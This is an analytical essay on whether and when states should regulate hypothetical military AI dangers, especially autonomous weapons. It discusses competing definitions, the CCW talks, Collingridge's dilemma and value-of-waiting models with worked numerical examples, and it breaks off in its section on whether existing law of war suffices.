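# When to Regulate Military AI Dangers That Are Still Hypothetical, and What Early Debate Is Worth

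## What makes a military AI danger hypothetical

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence reports to steering a weapon onto its target. Some of the harms attributed to it come from systems already in service. Others are hypothetical, meaning they depend on a capability, or on a use of one, that nobody has yet shown to exist. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether to write binding rules for such harms in advance. Most of the argument has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, though states dispute this definition.

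In 2024 Russia told the UN Secretary-General, in a submission on AI weapons, that talks to negotiate rules of behaviour for them were "premature". In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that the technology "is being deployed on the battlefield" and that delaying a treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia and the campaign seem to disagree about timing largely because they have different weapons in mind.

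States have held the debate mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In November 2026 they agreed only to keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

Those who think a new treaty is unnecessary usually point to legal weapons review, in which a state checks that it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. For example, under the US Air Force instruction cited in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (Anderson, 2016), reviewers ask whether a treaty or customary law forbids the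 weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. Article 36 prescribes no method, and states don't have to publish their results, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict a review was.

Human control is the requirement that people keep a real ability to judge, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". In its 2024 submission, the United States preferred the term "human judgment", because an operator who reflexively approves each strike the machine recommends may have full control of the weapon but exercise hardly any judgment. Russia accepts human control as a limit, but counts reliable components, restricted target types and mission time limits as ways of achieving it.

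### Four things the word can mean

Someone who calls a danger hypothetical may mean that the capability does not exist. That was the common view of autonomous weapons when the debate began. The law-of-war scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher wrote in 2013 that a ban was premature "since no such weapons have even left the drawing board" (quoted in Crootof 2015, *The Killer Robots Are Here*). *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, also placed fully autonomous weapons in the future, but it supported a ban.

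It is too early to write technical rules for a capability that does not exist, because nobody can set a maximum error rate without a machine to measure. But a government can already decide that no machine should perform a certain function, because that decision depends very little on how engineers would build the machine.

In other cases the capability exists but no armed force has fielded it, or a force has fielded the machine and keeps the capability switched off. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, for example, has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, a person controls decisions about lethal force. "Casualty" mode assumes that the crew is incapacitated and lets the system fire in defence by itself. A ship might sail for years without anyone selecting casualty mode. The objection that nobody knows what they would be regulating is much weaker in these cases, because engineers can test the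 capability. Article 36 also requires its parties to assess a weapon at this stage, and even earlier, while they are still studying it. A government that thinks it is too early for international rules on a prototype therefore has to explain why its own lawyers can assess the weapon but diplomats cannot yet discuss it. It might reply that its lawyers see secret test data and the diplomats do not. That is a fair reply, but waiting will not solve the problem of secrecy.

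Other weapons are already in service, but their harm is unproven. Russia holds that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators and so reduce unintended strikes on civilians, though its submission gives no figures. The United States worries that new restrictions would slow the adoption of precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. Opponents predict that machines will fail to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The existing figures come from easy cases. Israel credited its Iron Dome system with shooting down 90 percent of the rockets it engaged in the July 2014 conflict, but that rate is almost no guide to how well a machine would choose among people in a street. It may well be too early to judge the harm from such weapons, but they are in use now, and it is hardly too early to require the testing and reporting needed to judge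 it.

The oddest case is a danger that is hypothetical because nobody agrees what the weapon is. Time alone does not resolve that disagreement. The United States long considered a working definition unnecessary, but in 2024 it conceded that the lack of consensus about which weapons were under discussion had led states to different views of what the talks should produce. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that in Washington's own policy debate, still no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A capability may mature and test data may accumulate while states wait, but a shared definition requires their agreement, which a single state can delay indefinitely under a consensus rule. Not yet knowing what is being regulated can therefore be a sound reason to delay when a weapon has not been built, but a very poor one when states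 have not agreed on a definition.

### From idea to wide use

A weapon typically begins as an idea and then becomes a prototype. Its use is imminent once an armed force has committed money, units or orders to it and observers expect it in battle soon. This stage, which lasts until the weapon's first battle, is its viability window. First use comes next, followed by wide use, when forces plan around the weapon and would be worse off without it. One machine can be at several stages at once, because an armed force may rely on one of its functions every day and never have tried another.

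Ship and missile defences that fire automatically have been in wide use for decades. The American Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence against missiles and low-flying aircraft. It identifies possible targets from real-time data and checks whether each one is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it, and is moving at a speed within a set range. If so, the gun fires unless someone overrides it. Similar land-based systems, such as the American C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome, recommend a response, and an operator has seconds to give the command. These defences are the one case on which nearly everyone agrees. The United States describes them as in use "for decades without controversy", and Anderson wrote in 2016 that nobody seriously contested their legality in their intended settings.

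Drones that find their own targets have already been used, but probably not yet widely. The war in Ukraine pushed their development forward because electronic jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone that can finish an attack without the link more useful. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war had shown that AI-enabled weapons are useful and that jamming makes them necessary. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes arms with minimal human oversight as weapons that "may become common on battlefields", which implies that they were not common in November 2026.

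US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to combine and improve military drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later officials set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's name is weak evidence of how autonomous its drones are, because "drone operations" include a great many aircraft that a person flies by remote control. Van Rooijen's statement is more direct, but it comes from an advocate and does not separate a drone that picks its own target from one that homes in on a target its pilot has marked. By July 2026, before this distinction had become clear, a US Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's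 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records.

AI that proposes targets to humans is also in service. Van Rooijen's statement covers "AI in the targeting cycle", and Russia even lists AI that processes information for military decisions among its measures for reducing risk. Most definitions don't count such a system as an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the strike. But that approval may be a weak check, for reasons Crootof collects: people tend to trust a computer's conclusion over their own, their attention falls as they monitor more systems at once, and an operator with only seconds to respond may approve everything. So the technology is not hypothetical, but the harm people most fear from it is that human approval becomes a formality, and this is very hard to prove from outside. If an operator always agrees with the machine, the cause may be carelessness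 or sound proposals.

An AI decision to launch nuclear weapons remains an idea. No government has announced that it would let software make that decision, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of it. But the use is far more hypothetical than the capability. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders, and by most accounts it left the last step to a duty crew. A reckless state could replace such a crew with a program today, though the program would do the job badly. Diplomats therefore don't need to wait for the technology to become clearer, because they would be forbidding a delegation of authority, which they can already describe.

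Weapons designed or run by AI far beyond human ability are also still only an idea, and a vaguer one. As of December 2026, nobody has shown an AI that outperforms people across the board, or armed one. AI-designed weapons and AI commanders would probably arrive in different ways. A missile designed by such an AI could look like any other missile, and states define weapons by what they do, regardless of who designed them, so its first use might go unnoticed. An AI commanding a fleet of drones would be easier to notice but no easier to classify. The United States refuses to define autonomous weapons by how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, sensibly, because technical criteria go out of date. As a result, a superhuman commander and a Phalanx gun fall into the same class. These weapons could also remain an idea for a long time and then pass quickly through the later stages. Anderson observed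 that autonomous weapons use the same sensors, computing and mechanics as self-driving cars. If that holds here too, much of the prototype work would happen outside any weapons programme.

### Competing definitions

All of these placements assume some view of what counts as an autonomous weapon. With a different view, some of them move.

The US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more action from an operator. Weapons that an operator is watching and could override also count. The United States has said that its military surveyed its own practice with advanced weapons and wrote the definition to describe Aegis and Phalanx. Under this definition, autonomous weapons existed before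 the debate about them began.

The class is less clearly defined at its edges. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asked whether "select" means anything more than "detect". The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon included homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Gubrud (2015), a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed the basic definition because it set aside arguments about free will. But he objected that semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's special certification and so are free to go ahead, and he had earlier called the missile rule "a loophole The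 Terminator could walk through". Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that one weapon, such as C-RAM, can meet several of the definitions, depending on the mode its crew uses. According to the former official in War on the Rocks, many Pentagon insiders believed that the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while outside advocacy groups seemed to think that the department was stockpiling them.

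In 2024 the Russian Federation proposed a very different definition, under which an autonomous weapon is a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The words "other than ordnance" exclude missiles and other munitions, including the homing missiles that Americans argue about. Taken literally, "without any involvement" excludes any weapon that a person launches, supervises or can call back, which leaves the class almost empty. It even excludes weapons that meet the conditions Russia sets elsewhere in the same submission, where an official assigns the mission and an operator monitors the system continuously and can end the mission by command. Russia may have meant weapons that *can* do without an operator during a mission, which would bring its definition closer to the American one. But Russia adds that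 existing highly automated systems should not form a special category in need of immediate restrictions. On either reading, then, any new rule would leave out the weapons Russia already has and apply mostly to weapons that don't exist yet.

Britain once set a similar standard for autonomy. In 2011, its Ministry of Defence wrote of systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* treats as bordering on general artificial intelligence. A government that adopts such a standard can sincerely oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owns.

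Crootof argued against setting the bar this high in 2015, when scholars on both sides still assumed that autonomous weapons lay in the future. In Crootof's view, the important fact for the law of armed conflict is whether a person must take some positive step before a weapon uses lethal force on a specific target, and a power to veto is not such a step. A weapon is therefore autonomous if it can independently select and engage targets, based on conclusions it draws from the information it gathers and within limits that people have programmed. It is autonomous even if its crew prefers to use it in another mode. Crootof compares it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which is still an autonomous robot if its owner only ever sends it to one stain. By this definition Phalanx under Aegis is autonomous, but a landmine is not, because it reacts to a footstep without drawing any conclusions. Crootof concluded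 that autonomous weapons already exist, that armed forces draw little criticism for using them, and that they cannot be unlawful as a class. Crootof also inferred that states would be unlikely to give them up, and called for immediate international regulation.

Crootof's argument that autonomous weapons already exist is a strong reply to anyone who says there is nothing yet to regulate, but it offers weaker reassurance. A gun that lawfully shoots down missiles over open sea shows that some autonomous weapons are lawful in some places. A campaigner worried about machines that hunt people through a town can accept this without changing position. Crootof grants that there is a wide gap between the weapons of 2015 and the Terminator, but considers it less significant than the line between weapons that need a human act and weapons that do not. That may be right for the legal definition, but most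 of the disagreement about which dangers have arrived concerns weapons that fall within that gap.

Anderson's account is better suited to that question, although he used it to defend the opposite view of timing and called autonomous weapons "merely hypothetical". He argued that autonomy is a matter of degree. Every such system combines a machine with people, including the designers who wrote its program years earlier, and the human share can be larger or smaller. That share also varies with the task and the conditions. A weapon might choose its own targets among missiles in the air but not among people, or work alone in clear weather but need a person in a storm. Anyone who calls a weapon autonomous should therefore be ready to say for which tasks and under what conditions.

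Anderson and Crootof disagree little about the machines. Anderson conceded that ship and missile defences can be "fully autonomous" in practice, because they act faster than any supervisor could intervene, and that the human role in them may be partly nominal. They differ over what counts as a killer robot. Crootof counted these defences and concluded that killer robots already existed, while Anderson reserved the term for weapons with new AI capabilities, which he concluded had not yet arrived.

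If Anderson is right about degree and function, the claim that autonomous weapons are hypothetical is too coarse to be true or false unless it specifies the function, the kind of target and the surroundings. Weapons have fired automatically at incoming missiles for decades. Attacks by drones that find their own targets under jamming are recent, and public evidence of how much of the decision is automated is limited. A machine that selects targets among people in a crowded city, with nobody able to intervene, is a separate case, and evidence about missile defence does not settle whether such a machine exists yet or how it would behave.

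The American definition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, which also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests that the update could signal a major change in policy. If the Pentagon changes how it distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, some systems now in service will change category even though their hardware and software stay the same.

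## The trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn

Even if states agree on which weapon worries them, such as a drone that chooses its own human targets, they still have to decide when to write a rule for it. If they act early, they have to guess how the weapon will behave, but if they wait, they have to take it away from armies that may have come to rely on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

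David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this trade-off the dilemma of control. It combines an information problem with a power problem.

While a technology is young, its designers can still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify requiring changes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that these effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, use it widely and organise other activities around it. For example, testers can find out on a range whether a drone's software tells a tank from a bus, but not what an exhausted crew will let the software do in the third year of a war.

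The power problem comes later, once other activities depend on the technology. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's summary that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Some writers treat the dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), for example, use it to defend the European Union's AI Act in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. But the other half of the dilemma is a reason against early rules. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that prescriptive rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. If a 2012 rule had required every armed drone to keep a radio link to its pilot, it would have looked modest at the time. In Ukraine, where jamming cuts those links,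 the same rule would have prohibited armed drones that can fight without one.

Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later. Genus and Stirling explain that, in his account, every mistaken decision has a "control cost", the cost of applying the remedy. If nobody knows that cost in advance, options with low fixed costs are safer because abandoning them wastes less. It also helps to keep several technologies available and to favour those whose faults show up quickly. In cases including nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, Collingridge found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure made mistakes expensive to undo.

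By these criteria, mistakes with small drones are fairly easy to correct. A military can abandon a batch of cheap drones far more easily than an aircraft carrier, and it can fix some faults by changing the software. But Collingridge distinguished corrigibility, the ease of correcting a particular error, from controllability, how effectively, cheaply and quickly society can redirect the technology as a whole. Small drones may well be corrigible without being controllable, because other militaries can easily buy or copy them.

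His advice also doesn't say who should make the corrections. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over it. This is a serious gap for weapons, since many of those people live in the country under attack.

### How a weapon becomes entrenched

A technology becomes entrenched when investment, doctrine and dependence make it hard to restrict. Collingridge's cases were mostly civilian, but something similar can happen to weapons.

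One reason to act early is that an army has more to lose from a ban once it has paid to develop the weapon. Suppose a weapon is worth 12 to an army, and costs 10 to develop and 1 to maintain. A ban before development leaves the army only 1 worse off, because it loses the 12 but saves the 11 it would have spent. After development, the 10 is already spent and the ban saves only the 1 for maintenance, so the army loses 11. It can therefore resist the ban much harder without committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

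Doctrine, the official teaching on how a force fights, then comes to rely on the weapon. Commanders give drones jobs that artillery or piloted aircraft used to do, training schools drop the old methods, and the old equipment wears out. A ban at this point would leave the force without a replacement for some years. Organisations add to the pressure against a ban, as the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command will presumably have officers whose careers depend on its drones.

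When an army adopts a new weapon, its rivals copy it or look for ways to defeat it. If they copy it, giving it up becomes dangerous for any side that does so alone. Countermeasures can also entrench a weapon, as jamming did in Ukraine by making self-guiding drones more useful. Collingridge described a comparable trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners expanded supply in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. An army that buys autonomous weapons in case its rival does can likewise help push the rival into buying them.

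Exports give more governments an interest in keeping the weapon legal. The seller earns money from it, and each buyer plans its budgets and doctrine around it. Any buyer that belongs to the CCW can block a ban there. By then, the state that invented the weapon may regret it but be unable to get other states to give it up.

None of this shows that early restriction would have been right. Armies come to depend on weapons partly because the weapons work. Phalanx guns are entrenched, and almost nobody wants to take them off ships. Entrenchment makes a late rule harder to adopt, but that matters only if the rule turns out to be necessary.

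### What waiting is worth

Delay also has a benefit that economists can measure. This benefit, the value of waiting, is what decision-makers gain by postponing a costly decision until they know more.

The idea goes back to two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

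The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that may or may not contain something precious, such as useful genetic information. If it does, leaving the forest standing for good yields 320, and clearing it later yields 140. If it doesn't, leaving it standing yields 60, and clearing it later still yields 140. Assuming both cases are equally likely, an owner who leaves the forest alone for now but must decide today whether to clear it later does best to preserve it, and can expect 190. An owner who can decide after learning what the forest contains can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The chance to learn is therefore worth 40, and clearing the forest at once makes sense only if it yields more than 230, rather than the 190 threshold given by a conventional calculation.

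In general, if A and B are the uncertain payoffs of two choices and E stands for an average weighted by probability, then

value of waiting = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The first term is the payoff from choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the payoff from choosing without knowing it. The difference is never negative, although delay may have other disadvantages that outweigh it.

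Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) had already pointed out that firms can rarely recover what they spend on an investment but can often delay it. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, and it should count that loss as a cost of building. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the forest and factory models are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. According to the OECD chapter, if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

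Both sides of the dispute over weapons can use this mathematics, because it leaves open which decision to postpone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent. States should therefore hold back the weapon if fielding it is hard to reverse, like clearing a forest, or the treaty if adopting it is hard to reverse, like building a factory.

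Environmental economists have met the same conflict. According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, the sunk cost of a policy favours doing less or acting later, while irreversible pollution favours doing more or acting sooner. The economist Charles Sims reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. That may not be true for weapons, because a power company can't recover the money it spends on expensive filters, but a state that agrees not to buy a weapon spends very little at the outset. The state's main risk is falling behind a rival that ignores the rule, which may or may not be easy to reverse.

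The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines suggests that neither regulating early nor waiting has to be permanent. States banned the mines after decades of use, so wide use had not put them beyond control. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A state that leaves still needs time to rebuild the stocks and skills it gave up, and the need for consensus makes a CCW rule hard to amend as well as hard to adopt. But the spread of knowledge is probably harder to reverse than either kind of commitment, because a state can leave a treaty on its own but would need the cooperation of others to recall a targeting program they had copied.

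### Where the learning comes from

The value of waiting depends on how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may prove harmful. They had civilian technology such as generative AI in mind, and their model does not include weapons.

In their model a new technology improves faster than the old one. There is some probability, μ, of a "disaster", meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If disaster strikes, some sectors of the economy that use the technology can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to its capability. Society is neutral about risk and learns simply by waiting. A disaster that is coming arrives at an average rate λ, so every quiet year is mildly good news:

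dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By this equation, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and when growth is fast, a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit. If the potential damage is small compared with the technology's output,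 faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, though still gradually.

The 40 and 60 years are not advice for any real technology, because the illustration assumes that damage is one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution about the figures, and note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. The model is also hard to apply to armies, because its planner weighs everybody's gains and losses, and no such planner exists among states. Military advantage is also relative, so if two rivals adopt a weapon, their gains may cancel while the danger remains. The finding that firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage seems likely to carry over, since a state that uses its weapons abroad also bears only part of the damage.

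In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replied that the case for delay depends on "lab learning", in which people learn of the harm over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's own model, people discover harms only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they can reverse adoption, adopting quickly can be best, even at an expected short-run loss, because they find out sooner whether to stop. If they can't reverse it, they again have a reason for caution, though a little early use may still be worthwhile for what they learn from it.

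Weapons probably involve both kinds of learning, since a test range can reveal some faults and only war reveals others. But war is a bad setting for experiments. In Gans's model, full use reveals any harm with certainty, whereas armies keep data on their strikes secret. The civilians harmed by the experiment also never agreed to it. A government that defends early fielding as a way to learn should at least say what it will record and who will see the records.

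### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. The money spent on a rule and the military benefit lost to it total C = 10. The danger is real with probability p = 0.1 and, if real, does harm H = 1,000. A rule adopted now averts a share e of that harm. If states wait, they first learn whether the danger is real and adopt a rule only if it is. This late rule averts a share f of the harm.

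Acting now costs C + p(1 − e)H, because states pay for the rule whether or not they needed it. Waiting costs p[C + (1 − f)H], because they pay nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. With e and f both at 0.6, acting now costs 10 + 0.1 × 400 = 50, and waiting costs 0.1 × (10 + 400) = 41. The difference of 9 is what states save on average by not paying for an unnecessary rule. Other values of e and f change the result.

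| Situation | e | f | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A late rule works as well as an early one | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 41 |
| A late rule works slightly worse | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 51 |
| Entrenchment cripples the late rule | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 81 |
| Ignorance makes the early rule poor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 80 | 51 |

To find the probability at which the two choices cost the same, set the two expressions equal and cancel pH from both sides. This leaves (1 − p)C = p(e − f)H. The left side is the expected waste on an unnecessary rule, and the right side is the extra harm that states can expect to avert by being early. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

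p* = C / [C + (e − f)H].

Acting now is justified if the probability of the danger is above p*. With e = 0.6 and f = 0.5, p* is about 9 percent, so a 10 percent chance of the danger is just enough to justify an early rule. If f is 0.2 instead, p* is only 2.4 percent. If the late rule would work at least as well as the early one, no probability justifies acting now.

People who disagree about whether a danger is real disagree about p, but the gap between e and f can matter more. A sceptic who puts p at 3 percent should still act now if entrenchment will reduce f to 0.2. But someone who puts p at 90 percent should wait if ignorance limits e to 0.3 while f is 0.5.

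States can also prepare while they wait. Suppose that agreeing on definitions, drafting a rule and setting up tests costs 1 and raises f from 0.5 to 0.6. Waiting then costs 42, including the preparation, compared with 50 for acting now and 51 for waiting unprepared. Preparing beats waiting unprepared if the danger has more than a 1 percent chance of being real, and it beats acting now if that chance is below 90 percent. Public and diplomatic debate might be one form of such preparation. But if the debate leaves f at 0.5, waiting costs 52, which is 1 more than waiting unprepared.

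The case for acting early is also stronger if states can undo the rule. Suppose they recover its whole cost when they learn that the danger was false. Acting now then costs 41, the same as waiting and adopting an equally effective rule later. With full recovery, acting now is better whenever e is larger than f, however small p is. If states recover only half the cost, acting now costs 45.5. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions therefore applies to laws as well as machines.

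### If the truth arrives too late

The example has so far assumed that states always learn the truth in time, which is generous to waiting. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, they recognise it and agree on a rule while it can still avert a share f. If they fail, they suffer the whole harm. Waiting then costs

p[q(C + (1 − f)H) + (1 − q)H].

With f = 0.6 this cost comes to 100 − 59q, which is 41 if success is certain and 70.5 if the chance is even. Once q falls below about 85 percent, waiting costs more than acting now with e = 0.6. Even the poor early rule, at 80, costs less than waiting with f = 0.5 if q is below about 41 percent. Preparation also costs more than acting now once q is below about 86 percent, unless it raises q, as a system for reporting accidents might.

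False alarms matter much less here. If states had a one-in-five chance of adopting a late rule against a danger that wasn't real, waiting would cost only 1.8 more, because the harm is a hundred times the cost of the rule. False alarms would matter a good deal if the danger were small compared with the cost of controlling it.

For autonomous weapons, q may be low because the CCW works by consensus, so one party can block a rule even after all the others have recognised the danger. That party could also block an early rule, but the other states would then have time to try again or to try in another forum, which they might not have if they started late.

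### Whether the costs of delay multiply

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a stronger claim against delay. Complexity theory studies systems whose many parts interact, so that a small failure can spread. They argue that the costs of early intervention are "often linear and additive", but that if a risk spreads quickly through such a system, the costs of postponing action are "often multiplicative" and can be orders of magnitude larger. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread. They use the argument to refine the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection.

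In the worked example the gap can't be that large. Never acting costs pH = 100, and even a perfect early rule costs 10, so inaction can cost at most ten times as much. With e = 0.6 it costs only twice as much. In general, the ratio cannot exceed pH/C, so inaction can cost a hundred times as much as an early rule only if the expected harm is at least a hundred times the cost of the rule. Somebody has to show that the harm is that large, and an appeal to complexity does not show it.

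The pandemic analogy fits some weapons better than others. Infections spread without anyone's approval, and ten doublings turn one into more than a thousand, but a fleet of drones grows only as fast as budgets and factories allow. The analogy fits software better. If several armies' drones run the same targeting program, they all share its flaws, and two fleets that react to each other could escalate a clash before their commanders understood it. Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of interconnection as central and expect less severe risks from systems in closed environments. A ship's gun that shares no data with other weapons would be one of the safer cases.

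Their claim about the burdens of acting early is also more plausible for some measures than for others. They have in mind extra safeguards in response to interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and burdens like these probably do just add up. The burden of a ban may compound. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves every year, so the benefit that society forgoes grows every year too. A state that keeps to a ban while its rival cheats could also fall further behind each year. And if Russia and the United States are right that autonomy can spare civilians, more people would die for as long as a mistaken ban lasted. A treaty ban would also be harder to reverse than a lockdown, which governments can lift in a day, because amending a treaty usually takes years.

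Kolt and colleagues allow for all this, since they say only that the analysis can support precaution "in certain cases". Their argument is much stronger for early testing and reporting for weapons that share software than for an early ban on a whole class of weapons. The case for an early ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons doesn't depend on their argument. The harm would be enormous even if delay did not multiply it, and states lose little by giving up the option while none of them relies on it.

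## The argument that regulation would be premature

People who call a treaty on autonomous weapons premature usually give several reasons at once, and only some of them have to do with time. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can define a weapon that does not exist well enough to regulate it.
2. The existing law of war and legal weapons review already cover new weapons.
3. A ban would forfeit gains in precision that could spare civilians.
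4. Law-abiding states would obey a ban and other states would not.
5. Rules written later will be better informed.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have defended all five premises. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), their first essay on the subject, said that lethal autonomous machines would "inevitably" reach the battlefield. Russia has relied on most of the same premises at the CCW.

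### Defining a weapon nobody has built

Anderson argued in 2016 that a treaty written before the weapons exist can contain only sweeping principles, because diplomats have no machine to write detailed rules about. He thought this helped the campaigners, since states could easily read a strict enough principle as a ban. Carafano (2015), in *Don't Kill The Killer-Robots--Just Yet*, called it "questionable practice" to ban weapons that don't exist.

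*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) also raises the difficulty that autonomy will arrive gradually. It describes a robot that at first only alerts an operator to a threat. A later version attacks unless the operator vetoes it, and a still later one needs permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. Engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. Even a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines leaves it unclear whether a machine may fire at a tank with people inside.

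Experience with real weapons would make detailed rules easier to write, but it would not sharpen the line between automated and autonomous weapons. The line may even blur as automation advances and more weapons sit close to it. If a blurred line is a good reason to reject a treaty now, it will probably be a better one in twenty years. Steven Groves, an analyst whom Carafano quotes, called the proposed ban "unworkable" because it is difficult to describe what to prohibit, and that word fits this objection better than "premature" does.

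Campaigners answer that a treaty can define these weapons by what they do. Human Rights Watch has proposed one that would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data rather than following human inputs. This definition requires no forecast of how the machines will work. States would also accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. In a separate paper, Human Rights Watch cites the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent and notes that states wanted it partly to clarify the law and protect legitimate technology.

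But the laser protocol had an easier task. Anderson and colleagues note that it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A doctor can recognise blindness, whereas a bomb does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target. The wide functional definition also covers the missile defences that nearly everyone wants to keep, so the drafters would have to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) expect disagreement over "meaningful human control" as well, with the United States saying that its weapons already have the right amount and campaigners saying that no truly autonomous weapon ever could. They also expect some advanced militaries to endorse the phrase and build the weapons in secret.

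Ignorance about future weapons therefore makes it harder to write the exceptions than the main rule. States could agree on the rule first and write the exceptions later, but they would sign without knowing how much they were giving up.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a paper for the CCW talks, called the existing regulation "sufficient". The Russian Federation (2024) later told the CCW's parties that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need to be adapted.

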